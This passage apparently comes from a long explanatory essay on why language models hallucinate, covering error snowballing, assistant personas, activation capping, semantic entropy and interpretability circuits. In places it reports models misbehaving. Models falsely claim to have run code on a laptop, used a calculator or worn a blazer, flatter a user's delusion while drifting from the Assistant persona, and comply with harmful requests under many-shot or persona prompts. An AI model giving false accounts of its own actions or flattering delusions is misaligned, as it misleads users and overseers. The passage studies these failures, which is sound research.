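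The model's own answers also become part of the context, and it may treat them as evidence about the writer in the same way. One wrong answer sampled by chance can then affect the rest of the text. If two runs start from the same prompt and only one gets the first answer right, the run that got it wrong is almost four times as likely as the other to get the second answer wrong. This would turn small differences between runs into large ones.

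In the example, the error rate levels off at 50%, because no writer in it is wrong more often than that. Correct answers bring the rate back down, and after one wrong answer and four right ones it is lower than it was at the start.

### How errors snowball

Experiments on real models have found that one mistake can lead to another. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in a single step. In one set, each question was whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The other two sets were about the universities that US senators had attended and about connecting flights between cities.

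ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually answered "Yes" or "No" before giving reasons. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered no. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize their errors, because every claim was false and a model that tended to answer "No" would have done well.

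Zhang and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations did not come from a lack of knowledge. Once a model has answered "No" when asked whether a number is prime, a consistent continuation must include a factor, but a prime number has none except 1 and itself. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on senators and cut those on prime numbers to 10% or less. The remaining wrong answers usually had a snowballed error in their reasoning. Raising the temperature did not help.

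These are old models, and the experiment covers only errors within a single reply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors over many turns in newer models. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the small and medium-sized ones, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

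The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. Longer text alone could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong starting total, so carrying a mistake forward did not in itself lower the score.

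Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history had no errors and got worse when it had some, so the length of the text was not their problem. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that making models larger did not reduce it. The researchers describe it as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors", which is close to the careless writer in the example.

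Reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 family. Versions trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training had made the models less likely to produce the most probable continuation of the text. Alternatively, the models may hardly have used the history, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers and removing the history also helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

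Errors in ordinary conversation may be harder to recover from than the two-author example implies. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues (2025) that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. In the two-author example, recovery depends on a run of correct answers, but a model that has misunderstood a request may never produce such a run because each later reply builds on the misunderstanding.

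### Author inference or pattern copying

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing through the associations models learn between pieces of text, without referring to kinds of author. A false premise or a series of wrong answers strengthens the association with a false output. For instance, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, even when he isn't the answer.

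Copying is the simpler explanation for the prime numbers. After "No" and "It can be factored into", almost any model would continue with numbers, and this doesn't require it to have inferred an author who thinks 9677 is composite. Copying also explains why some wrong references reappeared later in the HalluHard conversations. It also explains a piece of GPT-3 output quoted by Andreas, in which "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" appears twice in a row. The text then says that the mother always made it when the narrator was a child. No coherent author would write this, and Andreas treats it as a case where author inference failed.

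The running totals are harder to explain by copying words. The correct total changes from turn to turn, so repeating an earlier wrong number would usually be an unlikely continuation. The model must pick up something more general, such as that the answers in this text tend to be wrong. It could represent this as a property of the writer or of the text, and the mixture calculation would be the same. Sinha and colleagues link the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

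In TruthfulQA, a prompt containing conspiracy theories about some subjects led GPT-3 to give false answers about others, which fits the idea that the model infers what kind of author it is imitating. Lin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mainly changed how often GPT-3 made a false claim instead of a non-committal reply. It barely changed the share of answers that were both true and informative. Caution is a trait of authors, so this also fits author inference, but it doesn't show that Professor Smith's name helped the model answer correctly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

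The best direct evidence for author inference comes from small networks, where researchers could find the representation of the author and change it. In large models, the evidence shows that errors spread, but not that an inferred author is the cause. One test would be to put wrong sums in a model's context and then ask it about history. A model that had inferred a careless writer should make more mistakes about history too, while one that had only learned that the sums in this text are wrong should not. The difference matters for predicting a model's errors, because if the model had inferred a careless writer, a mistake on one subject would be a reason to distrust its answers on all the others.

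## The assistant as an imitated character

If a base model writes as a certain kind of author would, a chatbot's replies must have some kind of author too. According to one influential view, that author is a character. The model writes the character's lines much as it would write a physicist's lines in a story, and tuning determines what the character is like.

The pseudonymous essay *Simulators* (janus, 2022) popularised this way of thinking. It distinguished the model, which continues text, from the people and things that appear in the text. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a base model believes in ghosts, because it can continue a believer's diary as readily as a sceptic's. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. It proposed using words such as "knows" and "wants" for the character a chatbot plays, without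 assuming that they are literally true of the model.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player chooses the object first and answers accordingly. A chatbot can open with "I've thought of something" without having fixed any object. It then generates answers that fit the earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object.

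Suppose the answers so far have established that the object is metal, belongs in a kitchen and is smaller than a shoe. The model now assigns a 50% probability to a spoon, 30% to a fork and 20% to a corkscrew, so two regenerated replies would name the same object only 38% of the time. If the user had first asked whether the object had prongs, a model with consistent probabilities would have output "yes" 30% of the time, which would have left a fork as the only option. The object therefore depends on the answers the model happens to give, when it should have been fixed beforehand and determined those answers.

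The chatbot's claim to have thought of something is a hallucination, because it is false, and also an imitation, because players usually open the game that way. A user can't tell from the conversation that the claim is false, since whatever object the chatbot names will fit its earlier answers. One exception is a model that puts nearly all its probability on one object, which fixes the object for practical purposes. Another is a reasoning model that writes down an object before it answers, since its later answers can depend on that object as long as the note stays in the context.

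Shanahan and colleagues think that a language model starts a conversation with a range of possible characters rather than a single one, and that each new reply narrows the range.

They also use role play to sort a chatbot's false statements into three kinds. A chatbot can make something up, repeat a falsehood "in good faith" because its training text was wrong or out of date, or play the part of someone who deceives. The table shows how a chatbot would typically respond to two simple checks in each case.

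| Kind of false statement | Example | If the user regenerates the reply | If the system prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up | An invented birthday | The date often changes | The model may decline, but it still lacks the date |
| In good faith | Last year's champion named as the current one | The same name comes back | The same name comes back |
| Deceptive role | A denial of a product recall that the system prompt ordered | The denial comes back | The denial may disappear |

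The checks are not conclusive, because a model can also give the same invented birthday on every run.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues turned the idea of role play into a theory of what tuning does, which they call the persona selection model. It has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes many possible versions of the Assistant, some of them rude or manipulative.
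2. Tuning acts as evidence about the Assistant. Each example answer makes the versions that would have given it more probable and the others less probable.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the conversation so far affect which version a user meets.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

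The evidence that tuned models reuse what they learned about people comes from inside the models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's internal state into "features", many of which are active on a recognisable kind of text. Marks and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its tuned version too. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features that were active where people in the training text were sarcastic, secretive or sycophantic, and strengthening these features gave the Assistant the same traits. These findings suggest reuse, although reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

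Berglund and colleagues (2023) provided evidence for the second part by training a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training included no examples of German replies, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, so a description of the character had changed how the model played it. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation for why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general.

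For the third part, they point to prompts that contain many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. After enough examples, a model may comply with a request it would normally refuse, because the examples are strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' internal states that correspond to traits, including a propensity to hallucinate. Both prompts and training data can move a model along these directions, as expected if both provide evidence about a character.

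The behavioural evidence for the fourth part is mixed. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", but popular science articles use the same phrases, so copying would explain this without any human character. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better example. It sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and made worse decisions when it did, which tuning seems unlikely to have rewarded.

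In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a half-sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that tuning encouraged this goal. The model probably took it from stories about AI. The researchers supplied the premise of a secret goal, so the reply is not evidence that Claude has one.

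The persona selection model allows for a chatbot to break character. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with many lines of Python code. Curly brackets can mark a placeholder in a program, and Claude apparently treated the conversation as part of one. In such cases, the Assistant's traits don't help predict the output.

### A laptop and a blazer

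Chatbots sometimes make false statements about themselves. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. The model also described mistakes it had made with this computer, such as miscopying a number that had wrapped onto a second line. A Claude model in charge of a vending machine business promised to bring a customer's order "in person" and described its outfit, a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

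These statements are hallucinations, since neither model had a body and o3 had no laptop. They also imitate what people write, but they differ from superstitions about mirrors, which are false no matter who repeats them. "I ran it on my laptop" is usually true when a person writes it, and was false here only because a model wrote it.

A human persona makes such claims likely because a person in the same position would write them. Programmers asked how they got a number often answer that they ran a script. The accurate answer for o3 would have been that it had generated the digits without running anything, but hardly anyone who wrote the training text had reason to say that. Making the Assistant more like a competent programmer could even make the false answer more likely, because competent programmers check their results by running code.

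The copying mistake fits the same explanation. Once the context contains a claim to have run the code, a copying slip is a common excuse for a wrong number. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has promised to deliver something in person might describe his clothes so that the customer can recognise him. The persona makes this kind of claim predictable, but not details such as the colour of the tie.

There are other possible explanations. If developers rewarded o3 for correct answers that it reached by running code, it could have learned to report running code and kept doing so when it could not run any. If the chatbot's software removed earlier reasoning from the context, the model could not look up how it had reached its answer, so it would have had to guess or admit that it did not know. It might also have learned that users prefer answers that sound verified. The model could represent its speaker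 as human under any of these explanations, but none of them requires it to.

The blazer is harder to explain by rewards, since describing clothes would not help a business sell anything. But the model's instructions had given it a person's job, and that alone could have led it to use shopkeepers' phrases. To test the persona explanation, researchers would need to change how the model represents its speaker and see whether it claims to have a human life more often.

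### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, ran an experiment of this kind on three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role from each model. After discarding the replies that did not play the role, they averaged the model's internal state over the rest to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

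They then looked for the directions in which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as bard, ghost and trickster to roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant. The model's ordinary replies lay close to the consultant's end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

where the first term is the average internal state during ordinary replies and the second is the average over all the roles that the model fully played.

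Next, they pushed the models' internal states away from the Assistant while the models answered questions about themselves. When the system prompt cast Qwen as an economist, the unmodified model wrote that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. When cast as a debugger, it wrote that it was Alex Carter, with more than ten years of experience. Changing how Qwen represented its speaker was therefore enough to produce claims much like those about the laptop and the blazer, although the system prompt had already assigned it a human job. The other models responded differently. Gemma, for example, rarely claimed to be human and tended to adopt nonhuman identities. The experiment does not show that the internal states of o3 or Claude had shifted in this way when they made their claims.

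The axis seems to exist before tuning. Lu and colleagues took it from tuned models and applied it to their base versions. Pushing the base models towards the Assistant made their text more likely to describe helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. This supports the claim that tuning builds the Assistant from personas learned in pretraining.

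### What moves a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular literary voice tended to cause this drift.

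The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, and a practical question can bring it back.

In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the model's internal state returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but when the user then asked about fake passports, it refused in half of the runs and gave harmful advice in others, depending on chance.

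Distance from the Assistant does not determine what a model will do. A model told to play an angel and one told to play a demon were about equally far from it, but the one playing the demon complied with more harmful requests. Across all roles, distance correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

Drift can also affect what a model presents as true. One simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but as the conversation moved it away from the Assistant, it told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

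### Holding the model in place

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the internal state *h* with

$$h - v \cdot \min\left(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0\right)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the state lies towards the Assistant and *τ* is the lowest value allowed. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5, a state with a value of 3 moves up to 5, while one with a value of 8 stays where it is. The method therefore changes the model only when it has drifted too far.

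Lu and colleagues applied capping to Qwen and Llama and tested them with 1,100 prompts that told them to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the replayed conversation about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion.

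But the original prompts had produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. A 60% cut from those rates would still leave 26% to 35%. Without a persona, the same models gave harmful replies to the harmful questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

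Holding a model near the Assistant might also make it worse at writing a villain's dialogue or imitating an author's style. This is the most obvious drawback, but the four ability tests were not designed to measure it and are unlikely to reveal it. The experiments also did not measure whether capping reduces factual hallucinations. Capping might stop Qwen from inventing a birthplace for itself, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a model that is acting as the Assistant from making up facts about other people.

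The three models were not frontier models, and none reasoned before answering during the experiments. The users in the long conversations were simulated, so real conversations with current chatbots may drift more or less than these did.

### Mistakes that people do not make

Many of the Assistant's mistakes do not resemble human mistakes, although they should if the Assistant is based on people. Models with advanced mathematical skills have identified 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and others have miscounted the Rs in "strawberry".

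Marks and colleagues respond with the example of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Either way, the author is trying to write a believable character. The example would count against the persona account only if the number had some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. They think that models' strange mistakes usually resemble the author's ignorance, in that the model tries to write a competent Assistant but lacks the ability to do it properly.

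This reply is convincing for the letter count, because receiving text as tokens independently explains why a model miscounts letters. Where there is no such explanation, the reply makes the theory hard to test, because one could attribute any unhumanlike behaviour to a failed attempt at a human character.

Claude Haiku 4.5's answer when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8 is a harder case. Its reasoning confirmed that the sum was correct, but its reply began with "No", called the sum incorrect, then apologised and concluded that it was true. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model represented the Assistant both as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says no to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, but failed to combine the two.

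A simpler explanation is that training made "No" a likely first word, and the model then had to continue from it. This explains the error without invoking a character, although the character may help explain the apology. When GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" about prime numbers, it defended the answer with false factors, whereas Haiku abandoned its "No". The persona selection model does not predict whether a chatbot will defend a mistaken answer or abandon it.

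Critics also object that the theory mostly explains results researchers already had, and could have explained the opposite results too. If training on careless answers makes a model malicious, the theory can explain this because malicious people sometimes give careless answers. If the model had become sloppy but stayed well-meaning, the theory could have explained that too, because most careless people mean no harm. Defenders can reply that the relevant comparison is with the model before training. If 3% of careless people are malicious and only 1% of people in general are, malice should become more likely, even if it remains rare. The theory then predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and even the direction depends on knowing those percentages.

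### Whether the character explains everything

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, people picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. An intermediate possibility is that tuning adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas.

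An invented example shows why this matters for answers such as "I don't know". Suppose a base model can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers tune it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. Bob would be honest in saying "I don't know", even though the model's parameters contain the answer. A user who knew everything about both characters would still need to know when the model switches between them.

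The evidence does not settle whether a hidden agent with consistent goals lies behind the assistant character. Without the dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a code file and continued the file. A base model might do the same, and Marks and colleagues take this behavior as evidence against such an agent.

Another experiment showed that tuning also affects how the model writes the user's lines. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and ended just before the result. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task Claude prefers, and tails meant a harmful request, which it strongly prefers to avoid. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the tuned model favoured the result that led to the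 preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

If tuning had changed only the Assistant, the user's coin should have stayed fair. The result could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have spread to the model's other characters. Marks and colleagues think much more tuning could make models less like personas. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when tuning grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

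### How the Assistant differs from other characters

Two later studies suggest that the Assistant isn't just one persona among many. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised 30 news articles in the voices of 22 personas. The model then judged, as each persona and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written each summary. When it judged as the Assistant, it was likely to say it had written the librarian's summaries and very unlikely to say it had written the pirate's.

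For personas far from the Assistant, such as the pirate, the best predictor of these judgements was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{persona}}(\text{text})$$

where *H* is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads the text in each role. A pirate tended to claim text that was easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant, whoever had written it. When G. replaced the Assistant in the formula with other personas, none worked as well overall. The Assistant therefore seems to serve as a reference point for other characters, though the study covers one model and the evidence for this is correlational.

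*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared features inside a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The model answered emotional messages as itself or in one of four roles: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about characters with strong emotions. The table shows how many of the selected features each pair of settings shared at three depths in the network.

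| Settings | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, which story characters lacked, and added others for style and subject. Strengthening some of the core features made the Assistant reappear in the middle of a role and comment on how to play it. In this model, the Assistant had only a limited resemblance to a character in a story that the model writes, which is roughly how Marks and colleagues describe it. Part of the difference between roles and stories comes from the task, because more than half of the features found only in stories had to do with starting a story.

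Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the Assistant's detached replies from the immersed style of role-play and stories. When a user expressed strong emotion to the ordinary Assistant, these features sometimes became active and the replies turned theatrical. Gemma switched to this style immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns, so a developer who tested only Llama's first replies could miss the change.

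## What a model knows about its own knowledge, and how fine-tuning disturbs it

A chatbot can reply "I don't know" when the model's parameters contain the answer, as in the example of Bob and the 2024 Olympics. It can also state a birthday that its parameters don't contain. Whether a model "knows that it does not know" depends on which of at least three definitions of knowing is used.

A model's lack of knowledge can show up in three places. The first is its probabilities: a model that spreads its probability over hundreds of dates does not strongly favor any one date, and anyone who can read the probabilities can see this. The second is a signal of familiarity inside the network, where activity differs between subjects that were common in the training text and those that were rare or absent. The third is the reply itself, in which the model can say that it doesn't know.

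A model's knowledge, its uncertainty, its familiarity with a subject and its statements about what it knows can be inconsistent with one another. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, which suggests that it had spread its probability over many dates, yet none of its replies expressed uncertainty. A man's name can be very familiar to a model even if his birthday never appeared in its training data. If developers tuned a model to decline every question about birthdays, it would claim not to know dates that it could have given correctly.

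### Semantic entropy

Outsiders can estimate how a model spreads its probability across answers by asking it the same question many times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a hallucination test based on this in *Nature* in June 2024. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by their research group, OATML, points out that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, and that these errors need not share a mechanism. The test targets answers that change from run to run.

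It has three steps. The researcher samples several answers to one question, then groups the answers that mean the same thing, as in the calibration tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups, a standard measure of spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*. If ten answers all fall into one group, *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0 and so is the entropy. If they split 4-3-3, the entropy is

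$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09$$

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10-0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 0.33 |
| 4-3-3 | 1.09 |
| 4-1-1-1-1-1-1 | 1.75 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |

Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers that all named Paris would score 2.30, the same as ten answers naming different cities. The measure also uses more information than the share of answers in the largest group, which is 40% whether the ten answers split 4-3-3 or 4-1-1-1-1-1-1.

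Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers agree with each other, so a model that is consistently wrong passes the test. Model A, which answered "Lyon" ten times, would score 0, while model B, which was right six times out of ten, would score 1.23. A superstition that a model repeats on every run would also pass. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Correct answers can also get a high score when a question has many of them. A model asked to name any French city could score 2.30 without making a mistake.

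Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes semantic entropy probes, a successor from Oxford that needs less computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, so this method relies on that state containing some sign of the network's uncertainty.

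### How a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, reports a sign of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. Without the dialogue format, the model continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the dialogue format, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

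The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others. In the dialogue format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features further. Other features push the model to name a sport, but for Batkin the push to decline is stronger. With Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

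To test this account, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Underspecified". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

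### Half-familiar names

The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, but the user wants a particular fact about the person. Familiarity usually indicates whether the model has that fact when the person is very famous or completely unknown. For people in between, the name can be familiar even though the model lacks the fact.

When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not name one with confidence. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features substantially, the model declined to answer. So the model probably recognised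 Karpathy's name and answered for that reason, without having the fact it was asked for.

The table shows why the risk is greatest in the middle, using invented figures.

| Subject | Questions answered, out of 100 | Share of answers that are right | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 5 | 0% | 5 |
| Half-familiar | 70 | 40% | 42 |
| Famous | 99 | 97% | 3 |

When a model doesn't recognise a name, it usually keeps to its default of declining to answer. When the name is famous, the model usually knows the fact as well. A half-familiar name is familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model often lacks the fact. HalluHard's results on little-known subjects fit this pattern, since models declined questions about invented works and hallucinated about obscure real ones. The circuit may also help explain why models invent references so often, even though most papers appear in many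 documents. A model may recognise a researcher's name and subject far better than it remembers who wrote which paper.

### Unanswerable questions and the commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer. Others came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or were missing one of the documents needed to answer them.

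Their measure uses the scores that the model gives to possible first tokens of its reply:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Δ is the difference between two scores the model gives to possible next tokens after a question. It is the highest score of any token that does not begin an admission such as "Don't know", minus the highest score of any token that does. If Δ is positive, the model favours answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which at a temperature of 1 makes the top answering token about 26 times as probable as the top admitting token. The sign of Δ matched whether the model's full reply gave an answer or admitted not knowing in 97.6% of cases.

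Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher Δ about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen's 9-billion-parameter model to 41% for Gemma's 4-billion-parameter one. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable but often answered them anyway.

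To find where this happens, Nguyen and colleagues gave each part of the network a gate that could weaken its output. The parts are attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The method relies on each part adding its output to a running total, from which the model computes the final scores. The researchers froze the model and trained the gates to raise Δ for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to close every gate and, in a separate run, pressure to open every gate.

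Parts whose gates stayed open against pressure to close count as promoting answers, and parts whose gates stayed closed against pressure to open count as promoting abstention. Together they form the commit-abstain circuit, which made up between 2% and 12% of the parts in each model. The parts that promote answers tend to come earlier in the network. On unanswerable questions, support for answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answered or declined. The push to decline came later and was often too weak to prevent an answer.

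Strengthening the parts for abstention by moderate amounts did reduce false answers, but at a price.

| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| For abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| For answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The two error rates total 61 to 63 points in every row. The intervention changed how cautious the models were but did not make them better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

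A small classifier that read each part of the circuit separately made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own Δ, and it wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. A classifier that read an equal number of randomly chosen parts did no better than Δ. The circuit therefore seems to contain information that the model loses when it adds the parts together. Semantic entropy did little better than chance in the same comparison, perhaps because ten identical admissions of ignorance score 0, just like ten identical correct answers.

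The parts that promote answers also seem to help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so the names of the two groups are somewhat misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues removed these parts, the models switched from declining to answering far more often than from answering to declining (31.7% against 3.4%).

The results also look like the reverse of Anthropic's. In Haiku, declining is the default and familiarity overrides it, whereas in the ten open models, answering builds up first and abstention is a late correction. Both descriptions could be right, because the studies used different models and methods, and a question with no answer is different from an unfamiliar name. In both, a model answers when its tendency to decline is too weak.

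Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their experiments don't show whether the same circuit fails when a fact exists but the model lacks it. Many of the most familiar hallucinations are of this kind, including wrong answers about Kalai's birthday and Karpathy's papers.

### Schulman's argument about example answers

Tuning determines when a model produces a reply like "I don't know", so the reply is not a direct reading of the network's internal state. When Haiku had to work out the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation inside the network, though their method could have missed one.

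John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. As The Decoder reported, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is "Sci-Fi", the model probably has that fact already, so it learns to state facts it knows. If another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, although the example itself is correct.

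Conversely, fine-tuning can teach a model to withhold what it knows. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can have this effect. The same logic applies if a writer who doesn't know a fact gives "I don't know" as the example answer, but the model does know it.

| Example answer | If the model has the fact, it learns to | If the model lacks the fact, it learns to |
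|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | State what it knows | Guess |
| "I don't know" | Withhold | Admit ignorance |

The person writing a training example chooses whether it gives an answer or says "I don't know", but can't see whether the model knows the answer. Having a second model write the examples doesn't solve the problem, because its knowledge also differs from that of the model being trained. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more for this reason. Leo Gao had described the same mismatch in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, where he stressed that a model lacking information the writer had will guess without warning the user.

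The argument rests on the assumption that a model has an internal signal for whether an example is unfamiliar. Without one, it could not learn to behave differently on unfamiliar questions. The experiments on Haiku support this assumption.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not have

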